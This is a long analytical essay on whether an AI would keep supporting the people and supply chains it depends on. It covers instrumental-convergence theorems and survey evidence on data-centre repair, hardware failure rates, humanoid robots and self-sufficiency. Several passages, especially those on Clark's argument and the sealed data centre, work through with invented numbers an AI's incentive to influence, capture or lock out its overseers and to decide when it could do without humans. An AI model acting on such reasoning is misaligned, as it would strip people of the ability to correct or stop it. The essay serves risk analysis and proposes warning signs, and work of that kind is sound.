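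Thorstad and Gallow direct these arguments at people who predict that an AI will seize power, but they apply equally to people who predict that it will provide support. A healthy chip industry may be very useful to an AI that never spends anything on it. The AI might find it cheaper to store spare chips, or it might leave the work to governments that already support the industry. Thorstad adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would seek power to such a degree that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An optimist about support needs a matching argument about degree, because an AI could support its suppliers just enough to keep the chips coming.

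Gallow proves that in a single decision between two options, an AI with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. On that result, if we know nothing about an AI's final goal, we should think it equally likely to spare an agent or take from it. The earlier calculations gave a different answer because they assumed that breakdown would be very bad for the AI's goal. Gallow doesn't assume this. Some of the desires he allows for favour breakdown, and some concern the act of sparing or taking itself.

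The bias Gallow found towards leaving less to chance appears once there are more than two options, if the AI's desires follow a normal distribution. He measures how little an option leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities, so a certain outcome scores 1 and an even chance of two outcomes scores about 0.71. The bias may give Neyer little help, even though sparing an agent is safer than gambling on whether it matters. If sparing has one certain outcome and taking has two, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, taking still scores about 0.999, which is too close to 1 for the bias to predict anything. Gallow notes that an attempt to wipe out humanity, by contrast, might leave a great deal to chance because its outcome could depend on how people responded.

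Gallow also finds that an AI with random desires tends to favour choices that allow it more choices later on. This tendency need not favour support, even though an AI that has broken down makes no more choices. In Gallow's example, an AI can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices than the safe option does, so, other things being equal, the AI is likely to play. Gallow concludes that we should not think a randomly motivated AI more likely than not to promote its own survival. Since support is useful mainly as a means to survival, this counts against the support claim in its most general form.

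Tarsney is kinder to survival. An AI that survives could usually do nothing at all, and the world would then go much as it would have gone without the AI. Survival therefore takes away no options and normally adds some. Tarsney proves that an AI with a randomly generated utility function is more likely than not to choose a strictly larger set of options, a property he calls strict instrumental convergence. (In the weak form, the AI is only at least as likely to choose it, and in the absolute form it is practically certain to.)

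Tarsney and Gallow disagree mostly because they assume different things about what an AI can care about. Gallow allows it to care about the route to an outcome as well as the outcome, so sparing an agent and taking from it can never lead to exactly the same result. In Tarsney's framework, the AI cares only about final outcomes, and different routes can lead to the same one. Tarsney's assumption seems better for an AI that wants paperclips, because it would care about the number of paperclips and not about how it had treated its technicians.

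Such an AI might still not spare a supplier, because sparing one usually means giving something up. If it spares the supplier, it loses g, so neither choice simply adds to its options. In such choices, power often doesn't predict what an AI with unknown goals will do. Tarsney proves this by comparing two kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With the first kind of power, the AI can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave each of the others at 1/6.

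An AI that is easy to please, content with every outcome but one, prefers the first kind of power because it can rule out the bad outcome and be sure of a good one. The second kind would give it only a 5/6 chance of a good outcome. An AI that is hard to please, with only one acceptable outcome, prefers the second kind, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. If breakdown is the one outcome the easily pleased AI wants to avoid, it will give up a lot to keep its suppliers. The AI that is hard to please might risk losing them if their resources gave it a better chance of the one outcome it wants.

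Support is therefore a convergent instrumental goal only for AIs that depend on others, need to run for a long time and have a lot to lose compared with what they could take. Many real systems could meet these conditions, but the claim that support is useful to "almost any AI" is too strong.

### Support without kindness

Even if an AI has good reason to keep its technicians working, it still has to decide how to get them to work. Neyer wrote that a hard dependency on other agents "makes them cooperative with the AGI", but he did not explain why it should. If anything, the AI's dependence gives a technician bargaining power, because he can refuse to work. The AI can pay him, or it can make it impossible for him to refuse, as the rulers in Ngo's comment did.

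Either paying a worker or forcing him to work might leave the AI better off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technician's work is worth 100 units a day to the AI and that he could earn 40 elsewhere. If the AI employs him freely, it has to pay him about 40 and keeps 60. If it locks him in, it spends 15 on food and 20 on guards, and his work is worth only 80 because he doesn't want to do it well. That leaves 45, so the AI does better to pay him. If technicians become scarce and other employers offer 60, free employment leaves the AI only 40, and it does better to lock him in. But other employers may then also be keener to shelter a technician who escapes. If the AI has to spend 30 on guards as a result, forced labour leaves it only 35, and it does better to pay him again. Being needed is therefore not enough to protect a worker, and may even make him a target, because his treatment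 also depends on whether he has somewhere to go.

Neyer made much the same point about whole countries. He asked how an AI could enslave people without a single global government. If several states remained and one of them did not enslave its people, he expected the AI's hardware in the other states to come under constant attack. He therefore thought that a malevolent AI that still depended on people would try to set up a world government, which would give it "a single leverage point for controlling human behavior". He regarded this as a warning sign and claimed that it was already happening, but his only support was a remark about Davos, where politicians and business leaders meet every year.

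The prediction does not depend on that claim, since an AI that needs people has an obvious reason to want control over them. A world government would also leave an unwilling technician with nowhere to go. But an AI worried about breakdown might see a danger in relying on one government, because that government's collapse could stop the AI's supplies everywhere at once.

People can have power without others losing out. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they are so meek that each would give way to any suggestion from the others, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But if people want different things and won't give way, one person's power limits another's. People can switch an AI off or change its goal, and an AI that wants to finish its work may not want to give way to them.

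Clark treats this power to override an AI as harmful to nearly any goal that requires the AI to keep running. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that full success is worth 1,000 units to the AI. If there is a 10% chance that people will intervene, and an intervention reduces the AI's success by 400 units, the threat lowers its expected success by 40 units. Clark compares four responses: the AI can accept this loss, make itself so useful that people are reluctant to intervene, influence people so that they become less inclined to intervene, or remove the people who could.

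Dependence gives an AI a strong reason not to remove humanity. If everything people supply is worth 600 units to the AI, removing them would mean giving up 600 units to save 40. But the suppliers are a large part of the human population, while only a small group of operators, laboratory staff and regulators can override the AI. As Clark observes, the AI would lose few of its supplies by locking out this group. It could therefore support the economy that keeps it running and still remove everyone's power to overrule it.

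Influence might take fewer resources and be harder to notice. Suppose an attempt to influence the overseers uses 2 units and has a 50% chance of recovering 30 of the 40 units the AI expects to lose, for an average gain of 13. There is also a 1% chance that the attempt provokes an intervention that makes the AI lose 500 units, 460 more than it already expected to lose. This risk reduces the average gain by 4.6 units, to 8.4. If the chance were 3%, the AI would lose slightly on average by trying.

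Clark argues that an AI whose final goal is human welfare could have the same incentive. It would have no reason to kill people, since that would defeat its goal. But its overseers might intervene because of legal liability, competition or political pressure, and so reduce the welfare it produces. The AI might be able to make them less likely to intervene without hurting anybody. Even if it did hurt them, the loss would be tiny compared with everybody's total welfare. For example, if 1,000 people oversee an AI that serves 100 million, and everybody's welfare counts equally, the overseers have one part in 100,000 of the total, or 0.01 units out of 1,000. The AI would accept losing that to gain 8.4 units.

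The result depends on what the AI counts as welfare. Clark accepts that on some theories everybody is worse off under a power that nobody can hold to account. If this made each person 1% worse off, total welfare would fall by 10 units, which is more than the AI would gain. An AI can also make people less likely to intervene by behaving well and letting them see this, which Clark calls trust. If it does so by damaging their information, their options or their ability to act together, Clark calls it capture. If an AI values welfare but not people's informed control, its final goal gives it no reason to prefer trust to capture.

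The incentive is weak if people rarely intervene. If the chance of intervention is 1% instead of 10%, the AI expects to lose only 4 units to it. An attempt with a 50% chance of success would then recover at most 2 units on average, and making the attempt uses up 2. The argument also applies only to an AI that sees no benefit in being corrected. Clark calls such an AI "settled" and says people disagree about how common settled AIs are.

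Neyer's AI would not be settled in this sense if it understood its own position. It doesn't know where its dependencies end, so it might be about to dismantle a power station it needs. If there were a 5% chance that its overseers would save it from a mistake that would lose it all 1,000 units, their power to stop it would be worth 50 units to the AI, which is more than the 40 units it loses because they have that power. But as the AI learned more about its suppliers, it would make fewer such mistakes and have less reason to keep people who can overrule it.

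## How far AI systems depend on people today

An AI running in a data centre today depends on far more people outside the building than inside it. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that found AI data centres typically employ 15 to 300 workers. Even Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which covers nine square kilometres, will offer only about 1,000 permanent jobs. If robots took over all these jobs, people would still do most of the work that the AI depends on.

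### From one chip to the mines

Most large AI systems run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. In the cluster described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), each server holds eight GPUs, and all the servers have to keep in step during training, so one failed chip can interrupt the whole job. Software can restart the job on a spare server, but somebody still has to deal with the broken one. According to *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (2024), by Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues at Microsoft Research, people do most physical repairs by hand in most data centres. The software issues a ticket describing the fault and its location, and a skilled technician goes to fix it, usually within days and sometimes within hours.

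Network cables need a lot of this work. An optical cable plugs into a transceiver, a small device that turns electrical signals into light and back. When a link fails, a technician first takes the transceiver out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in, which Hong and colleagues call surprisingly effective. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fibre, because a speck of dirt can make a link cut in and out. If that doesn't work, the technician replaces the transceivers, then the cable, which usually means laying new fibre beside and above the racks, and finally the switch or network card. The work is similar between data centres. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) describes software that raises alarms and field technicians who go out to mend the fibre.

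A data centre may need people to restart its cooling even when nothing has broken. At a Microsoft data centre in Australia, a dip in the electricity supply tripped the cooling units. DatacenterDynamics reported that there were too few staff on site to restart them, so the automated system shut down servers to stop them overheating.

Data centres get their electricity from a grid that people balance and repair. Their back-up generators typically have fuel for a day or two. Gas-fired power stations need wells and pipelines, and nuclear ones need new fuel every 18 to 24 months. Solar panels need no fuel, but the electronics that connect them to the grid wear out.

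AI systems also depend on outside companies for repairs and spare parts. In a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips described in *SIGMA* (2025), waiting for an outside company to service the chips was the main cause of delay in server repairs. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates a cluster in which replacing failed hardware takes three to five days, and notes that parts in high demand may take longer.

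A new GPU most likely comes from a factory run by TSMC in Taiwan. Machines already carry the silicon from step to step there, but people maintain the machines and find out why a batch has gone wrong. The finest patterns on the chip require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, using mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. Those firms have their own suppliers, and ultimately people mine the quartz, copper and coal and truck them out. To do without people, an AI would have to replace all this work or manage without its products.

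### How often the hardware fails

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Lablup, a company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. According to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, hardware caused 78% of the failures. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every half hour, and Lablup cites an independent estimate of about the same rate.

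Hardware accounts for a smaller share in other records. In ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, 55.8% of failures were hardware faults inside the servers and 28% were software faults inside them. GPU memory errors were the most common single fault, at 38.9%. For another ByteDance cluster, of more than 1,000 GPUs, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 41% of maintenance tickets to hardware, 13% to the building or its environment and 46% to software. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Meta counted interruptions to one very large job, while a ticket can concern a fault that interrupts nothing.

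Failure rates also differ between kinds of equipment and change over time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that memory errors are about three times as frequent on the H100, the GPU Meta used for Llama 3, as on the older A100. At Alibaba, only 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches failed each month. In one cluster of 16,000 A100s, the failure rate varied sevenfold over time.

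The support claim depends more on how often someone has to physically work on the hardware than on how often it fails, but the published logs contain much less information about physical work. Lablup's cluster of 504 GPUs had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of them produced a GPU error code, and the recommended action for each code is to restart the program or the server, or to reset the GPU, all of which software can do. The other seven were unreachable machines and problems such as poor performance, and some of them may have needed a technician. IBM's experience was worse. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

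Software has taken over much of the work of keeping jobs running. In the *SIGMA* cluster, the share of hardware failures from which jobs recovered without human help rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July, though the servers still had to wait for repair. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that in one month of 2018, software at Facebook fixed 99.7% of failures in the switches that serve individual racks and alerted technicians to the rest. Without technicians, the switches that software can't fix would stay broken, and their number would grow every month.

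### What robots can do in a data centre

Under fairly easy conditions, a robot can now usually re-seat an optical cable, the task that gave Neyer so much trouble at Google. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues) describes a robot built at Microsoft Research that photographs the cables with two cameras, builds a 3D model of them, and plans a path for its gripper that pushes other cables aside. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials on real equipment, with the cables rearranged each time.

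Most of the failures were at the edges of the switch, where the bundled cables crowd together. If the robot fails at a port because of crowded cables, it will probably fail there again. Two attempts would therefore probably succeed less often than the 97% or so expected if failures were random. The trials also used only a single row of cables, and real racks can have several.

The same laboratory has built a robot that cleans transceivers and fibre ends. It inspects a cable with eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and requests human help when it can't confirm that the parts are clean. Hong and colleagues had not yet tried to make robots lay new fibre. They rank automation from Level 0, where technicians do everything, to Level 4, where robots do every repair in the data centre without supervision. In 2024 they were working mainly on Levels 1 and 2, in which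 people operate or supervise the robots. They thought it would be many years before an entire data centre could maintain itself, but expected the later levels to be easier after Level 2.

Meta has begun testing robots in working data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relies on interviews by WIRED, says a pair of two-armed robots have been practising cable work at Meta's site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are still slower than technicians, and people supervise them. Other robots re-seat components at a site in Ohio, and Meta is testing a robotic arm to switch servers off and on. One worker said a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company,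 told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

Cables are hard for robots to handle because they bend, tangle and hide one another. In *CRAFT*, Chen, Chitambar and colleagues (2026) still describe routing them as a challenge in factories, and they built a gripper with rollers to stop cables jamming. Inspection is easier, and several data center operators already use four-legged robots for it. In *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, Jacobs describes a site in Utah where these robots look for overheating equipment and alert the technicians, who then have to fix it.

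Robots also break down, and Hong and colleagues worry that data-centre technicians might end up repairing robots instead. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a way for robots to maintain each other in orbit, where technicians can't easily visit. Fixed robot arms would repair mobile robots, the mobile robots would bring parts to the arms, and each working area would have at least one complete spare robot. If all the local robots failed, a visiting spacecraft could replace them, and people would intervene only if that failed too.

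The paper considers such a group of four robots, any two of which can make critical repairs. It calculates that if each robot is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, at least two will be available 99.95% of the time. The paper calls this figure optimistic because robots that share software, rails, tools or power can fail together. As a hypothetical example, if a shared fault stopped all four robots 1% of the time, the group would be unable to make critical repairs for about twenty times as long as the first calculation suggests. An AI that replaced many independent repair workers with identical robots could face the same problem on a larger scale.

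### How long could an AI run without people?

Neyer repeated his argument in a later essay, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, and a commenter replied that an AI would only have to keep enough of its hardware running until it had its own repair and manufacturing system. It could hold many of its drives in reserve, store more copies of its data, and run for a decade without maintenance. The commenter added that silicon chips, the hardest parts to make, are less likely to fail than larger parts such as fans, disks and capacitors.

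Operators already do something similar. *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations*, by Berger, You and colleagues, describes Hyrax, a Microsoft system that reduces the need for immediate repairs. In 2018 Microsoft also sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney islands in Scotland, where nobody could reach them, and raised it two years later. It reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land, perhaps because they were in dry nitrogen and nobody knocked into them. But their electricity came by cable from a grid on shore that people maintained.

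We can roughly test the commenter's figure of a decade with the failure rates above, assuming that every hardware failure permanently removes one machine and that the failure rate stays constant. For Llama 3, we count each GPU as a machine, so 327 hardware failures among 16,384 GPUs in 54 days mean a loss of about 13% a year. We treat IBM's rates as shares of all machines.

| Failure rate used | Machines left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
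|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training, about 13% a year | 87% | 51% | 26% |
| IBM, lower figure, 2% a month | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| IBM, upper figure, 5% a month | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

If an AI could get by on one-hundredth of the machines it started with, its hardware would last about 34 years at the Llama 3 failure rate, 19 years at IBM's lower rate and seven and a half at IBM's upper rate. A decade is therefore not an absurd estimate for an AI that starts with a lot of computing hardware and can manage with little. The calculation counts every failure as permanent, which is too pessimistic because a restart often brings a GPU back, but it also assumes that ten-year-old machines fail no faster than new ones, which is too optimistic. GPU memory was the most common source of trouble in ByteDance's clusters, which is some evidence against the commenter's faith in silicon, though many memory errors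 need only a restart.

The building and its power supply are a bigger problem. Losing half its GPUs might only slow an AI down, but losing all its cooling or electricity would stop it, even if most of its chips still worked. As an invented example, suppose an AI needs ten shared systems, such as pumps, transformers and a power station, and each has a 90% chance of lasting a year without people maintaining it. The chance that all ten last one year is about 35%, and the chance that they all last five years is about 0.5%.

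With two independent copies of each system, the chance of getting through the first year would rise to about 90%. But the AI would have to arrange this beforehand, and in many places people would have to build the copies. Copies that both ran on gas from the same pipeline wouldn't be independent. The commenter thought similar methods could protect the power supply, but standby drives are much easier to arrange than a standby gas field.

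A few capable robots could change this estimate greatly. If robots could restart cooling units, swap pumps and keep a solar farm connected, the AI could use whatever spare parts people had left behind and would not need a chip factory immediately. But the robots would have to be able to do this work when human help stopped, and the trials at Microsoft and Meta have not reached that point.

### Closure and the hardest parts to make

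If an AI can't make new parts, repairs only delay its eventual failure. A 1980 NASA summer study considered a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. The study used the term "closure" for how far such a system can supply its own needs. For parts, closure is the share that the system can make itself. The study cited earlier work on space manufacturing that put attainable closure at 90–96%. The remaining 4–10%, which the study called "vitamin parts", would have to come from Earth. Its examples included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

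Suppose a factory weighs 1,000 tonnes and can make 96% of its own parts by weight (96% closure). Each copy needs 40 tonnes of imported parts, so a stockpile of 400 tonnes runs out after ten copies. A high closure percentage can therefore make a factory look more independent than it is. This problem is especially serious for an AI, because it runs on microelectronics, which are among the imported "vitamin" parts. An AI with robots that could make everything except advanced chips might have 99% closure by weight and still depend completely on TSMC and ASML for new hardware.

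An AI on Earth would have an advantage over the lunar factory, because it could use an economy that already makes every part it needs. But that economy can't make those parts without human labour, so the AI would have to supply the labour itself or redesign production to need less of it. It might also manage with worse chips that are easier to make, though these would give it less computing power for the same electricity.

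No one in the exchanges with Neyer used evidence about these steps to estimate when an AI would become self-sufficient. Neyer wrote of the AI gradually automating people away over 100 years, and a commenter asked why he had picked that number. The commenter who proposed standby drives expected a fairly short gap between losing human labour and having a working supply chain, but said it could be longer if robots trained in simulation coped badly with the real world, if the AI was not much better than people at robotics research, or if existing robots lacked the necessary hardware as well as the software.

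The Microsoft robot offers a little evidence that training in simulation can carry over well to the real world for one narrow task. Sarantopoulos and colleagues trained the part of its vision system that locates the transceivers' pull tabs on 10,000 computer-generated examples, and it worked well on real images. The planning method succeeded in 92.6% of simulated scenes, and the whole robot succeeded 83.3% of the time in reality. However, in simulation the gripper only had to reach the right position, while the real robot also had to grasp the transceiver and re-seat it. Hong and colleagues' estimate of "many years" for a data centre that maintains itself doesn't cover making the spare parts, which such a data centre could still buy. But they were writing in 2024 about the efforts of human engineers, and an AI that did robotics research itself might produce a self-maintaining data centre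 sooner.

### The sealed data centre as a warning sign

Neyer's proposed warning sign was a sealed data centre that would need nothing from outside except discarded consumer electronics to "eat". He called its appearance "a big red flag" and thought it was still far off. In the later essay, he also suggested tracking, in the meantime, how often data centres, long-distance optical networks and power plants need human intervention. The more often they need it, the riskier it would be for an AI to do anything except keep the economy going.

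No data centre described in these trials comes close to Neyer's. Even one with no staff would not count if it still bought GPUs from Taiwan and electricity from the grid. For Neyer's purpose, it matters whether a data centre can make its own parts as well as maintain itself. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* openly states the goal of self-maintaining data centres, which an operator can want simply to reduce delays and repair costs.

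His measure of human interventions is easier to use but can mislead. In the *SIGMA* cluster, the share of failures that needed people to get a job running again fell from 57% to 2% in four months, but the cluster still relied on an outside company to repair its chips. Counting only those interventions would make the system look almost independent. A better measure would count separately how often people restart software, replace parts, and make those parts.

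A more serious weakness of the sealed data centre as a warning sign is that an AI might be able to do without people before one exists. The AI would need enough spare parts, power and robots to last until it could make its own. For example, if its hardware and stocks would last six years, it could survive losing all human help today if it could build a supply chain in five years, but not if that took seven. People watching for a sealed data centre would see no difference between these two cases, because there would be none in either.

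They would learn more by tracking both numbers, starting with the stocks of spare GPUs, the power sources that run unattended, and the repairs that robots can do without help. Some of this would be hard to interpret, because a company that fears a trade war also has good reason to stockpile chips. An AI planning to do without people might also estimate the two numbers, and it could get either one wrong. If it overestimated its stocks or underestimated how long it would take to build a chip factory, it might give up its human suppliers too soon and break down a few years later.

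## Are humans poor workers compared with advanced robots?

Hobson's remark that humans aren't as efficient workers as advanced robots could mean that no human could match the best robot technology will ever allow, or that robots already do the work more cheaply. The second claim depends on present prices and engineering. Even if both were true, an AI that already had people working for it would have to decide whether building the robots was worth the expense and danger.

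Hobson is almost certainly right about the limit of technology. He imagined that the AI's ideal future would consist of self-replicating space probes travelling at nearly the speed of light, with no place for people. An AI with unlimited engineering skill could choose among all possible workers, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best one were a person. The best one might still resemble a living thing, since Neyer was right that living bodies repair and copy themselves. But the limit of technology may be very far off, and an AI has to get its processors replaced in the meantime.

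### Hobson's complaints and Neyer's replies

Hobson complained that people take a long time to train, whereas an AI could send instructions to a welding robot and have it start at once. But somebody has to work out the instructions first. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserts and solders the cables in electric motors. The robot needed less than 20 minutes of recorded examples for each task, but the engineers spent a year developing the system and installing it in the factory.

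The advantage of software is that an AI can copy it. Suppose the software for a robot to do a job takes 52 weeks to develop, and a person can learn the job in four. Training a person is much quicker if there is only one position to fill, but with more than 13 identical positions, developing the software takes less time than the total spent training people.

Hobson's other complaints vary in strength. People have no built-in radio receivers or radiation detectors, but they can carry them. Radiation and many useful chemicals harm people, so an AI would have to shield its workers from its nuclear reactors. Robots also have weaknesses. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes humanoid robots in a Chinese bearing factory that had trouble with oil stains and changing light, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists steam, grease and wet surfaces among the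 things a robot in a commercial kitchen would have to withstand.

Hobson also called people a mess of spaghetti code with no access ports for debugging. An AI can read a robot's memory more easily than a technician's, although it can ask the technician what went wrong. But robots that learn from examples can be hard to debug too. Kim and colleagues used learning only for the steps that needed it, partly because they found it difficult to check a system that had learned the whole job. Neyer added that the standard computer design already gives up some efficiency to make debugging easier.

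The fact that people can do a task is a poor guide to whether engineers will soon build a robot that can. Hobson argued that such a task is probably fairly easy, because evolution is a slow and clumsy designer, and this may be true at the limit of technology. But 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026), a Chinese news report, says some people in the industry would consider it a big step for a humanoid to tighten screws well. A mechanic lines up the thread and adjusts the angle by hand if a nut is slightly off size, which is hard for a robot.

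Neyer's list of human advantages begins with cheap materials. People consist mostly of carbon and water, and he thought that the materials for robots were much scarcer. But materials are a small part of a robot's cost, and steel and aluminium are not rare. His better point is that the same human body can unplug a fibre-optic cable or debug a neural network. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* explains that engineers usually give a robot one job in a well-defined space. Human versatility matters a great deal in a data centre or a repair shop, where the next job may be unlike the last, but less if an AI has enough work of one kind to justify a special machine.

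### The sunlight in an hour's work

Neyer put a person's power consumption at about 90 watts. Hobson replied that people have to eat plants, and that photosynthesis is ten times worse than solar panels, even if people eat nothing but potatoes. Neither gave a source, and the other inputs in the following calculation are also assumptions.

Suppose a person uses 100 watts around the clock, which is 2,400 watt-hours a day, and works for eight hours. Each hour of work then takes 300 watt-hours of food. If farming turns 1% of the sunlight on a field into food, that hour requires 30 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of sunlight. Now suppose a robot draws 500 watts, its solar panels capture 20% of the sunlight, and 80% of the electricity survives storage. An hour of the robot's work requires

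500 ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) = 3,125 watt-hours

or about 3.1 kWh of sunlight. If the robot works as fast as the person, it needs about a tenth as much sunlight. The gap is smaller on the two men's own figures. With Neyer's 90 watts, and with farming at 2% so that panels are ten times better, the person needs 13.5 kWh, a little over four times as much as the robot.

A figure of 500 watts is plausible for a humanoid. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) puts the energy used per metre walked, divided by body weight, at about 0.2 for people and more than 0.7 for today's humanoids. At 1.3 metres per second, a 70-kilogram person would therefore use about 180 watts and a humanoid of the same weight at least 625, though a robot standing at a bench should need less. In simulations of the same movements, *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) found human muscles 3.3 times more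 efficient on average than robot actuators, the motors that move the joints.

So the human body uses less energy than the robot, and people need more sunlight per hour of work only because plants capture so little of its energy. If a factory could turn electricity into food at 50% efficiency, an hour of human work would need 3 kWh of sunlight, slightly less than an hour of the robot's. Other changes to the assumptions can also reverse the result.

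| Worker | Sunlight for the work a person does in an hour |
|---|---|
| Person, food only | 30 kWh |
| Person, food for a life of 80 years with 80,000 hours of work | 88 kWh |
| Person, food plus 2,000 watts around the clock for heating, transport and goods | 68 kWh |
| Robot as fast as a person | 3.1 kWh |
| Same robot, with another 1,000 watts for computing | 9.4 kWh |
| Same robot, half as fast as a person | 6.3 kWh |
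| Same robot, ten times slower than a person | 31 kWh |
| Same robot, if it takes 5,000 kWh to make and lasts 10,000 hours | 6.3 kWh |
| Same robot, if it takes 5,000 kWh to make and lasts 1,000 hours | 34 kWh |

Computing could use a lot of a robot's energy. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) notes that running AI models on board a humanoid draws significant power and quickly drains its battery. A short working life is worse, because the robot then does too little work to make up for the energy used to build it.

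Including childhood and retirement nearly triples the sunlight needed for an hour of human work, but several billion adults are already alive, and an AI wouldn't have to raise them again. Giving their jobs to robots wouldn't save the food they eat if they stayed alive. The AI would save the sunlight used to support people only if it also took the farmland or stopped people from having children.

Sunlight also doesn't limit production today, since an AI would run out of working robots long before it ran out of desert for solar panels. Hobson had in mind a later stage, when robots have multiplied until resources become the limiting factor. A tenfold difference in sunlight would then be a strong reason to replace people, but it has little to do with whether an AI would replace them now.

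### What robots managed in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed comparison on a working production line comes from Kim and colleagues, who all work for Neuromeka, the South Korean company that built the robot. The robot ran for 5 hours 10 minutes and finished 108 motors. It averaged 159 seconds per motor, excluding pauses and slowdowns caused by people nearby, while experienced workers averaged 141 seconds. The robot completed 322 of 324 cable operations, and a person corrected the other two in about 47 seconds each.

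The workers rest for ten minutes in every hour to comply with Korean law, which raises their average to about 169 seconds per motor. The robot averaged about 172 seconds over its whole run, including pauses. Over a full shift, the two would produce almost the same amount. But the robot needed a worker to load parts and remove finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes.

The factory gained more by having people and the robot work side by side. One operator used to run a dipping machine, solder the cables and test the motors in turn, which took about 319 seconds per motor. Kim and colleagues estimate that this stage would take 160 to 176 seconds if the robot soldered while the operator did the other two tasks. Making a motor takes nearly an hour altogether, so total output would rise by only about 5%.

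Humanoids are further behind. In the bearing factory, according to City News Service, they take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. A fixed robotic arm is faster than either, taking as little as 10 seconds, but the factory uses humanoids because a fixed arm is hard to adapt when production changes. The humanoids succeed more than 98% of the time, but even at 98%, a robot working at this speed would fail about once every half hour.

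Other manufacturers admit that their humanoids are slow. Jacobs, in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, reports that the Chinese company UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30–50% as productive as a human worker and hopes to reach 80% by 2027. A person still has to change the robot's hands between tasks. The maker of a humanoid for clothing factories told 潮新闻 that the robot was 20–30% as efficient as a worker, and the reporter watched it take ten seconds to put a piece of cloth on a table. One customer, BMW, has tested robots from the American company Figure AI in South Carolina, and AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor* quotes a BMW logistics executive as saying that "they're still slower than humans."

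The best result for a humanoid comes from a contest that Figure held in May 2026. *C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that an intern sorted parcels against a robot for ten hours and won by only 192 parcels. Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To jest złoto* (2026) gives the scores as 12,924 and 12,732. The intern had no training for the job and took the breaks that Californian law requires. Figure also chose the task, which was to turn each parcel so that its barcode faced down, and nobody independent supervised the contest. In the company's earlier livestream of the same work, three robots took turns, and two charged or waited while the third sorted. If a robot needs to spend two-thirds of its time charging or waiting, it works about eight hours a day, like a person.

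Not all robots need such long breaks to charge. Robozaps' *challenges in humanoid robotics*, a weak source that repeats numbers from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, says Agility's Digit runs for 90 minutes and then charges for nine minutes. It says Figure's previous model, the Figure 02, runs for two to three hours.

Good figures on how long humanoids run between failures are hard to find. City News Service says that the robots in the bearing factory meet the required standard but doesn't say what the standard is. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that a Figure 02 has worked for more than 1,250 hours at BMW, but not how often it needed repair. Research tests are usually much shorter. *Habilis-β* (2026) counts how often people have to step in during a continuous run, which typically lasts one hour. A test that short can show whether a robot often gets stuck, but not whether its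 joints will wear out within a month.

*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* proposes a target for its kitchen robot of hundreds of hours between failures and at most about one human takeover per hour at busy times. A robot that worked around the clock and failed every 300 hours would need a repair about every twelve days. Neyer's self-repairing worker has a clear advantage here, because a cut on a technician's hand usually heals on its own.

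### What an hour of robot work costs

The price of a humanoid depends on what it can do. The Chinese company Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) says it shipped more than 5,500 that year, so the average price was at most about 158,000 yuan, or $23,000. But most buyers are universities and government-backed projects that use humanoids for research, teaching and demonstrations, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing*. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's much higher estimate of roughly $200,000 per humanoid today and $50,000 by 2050.

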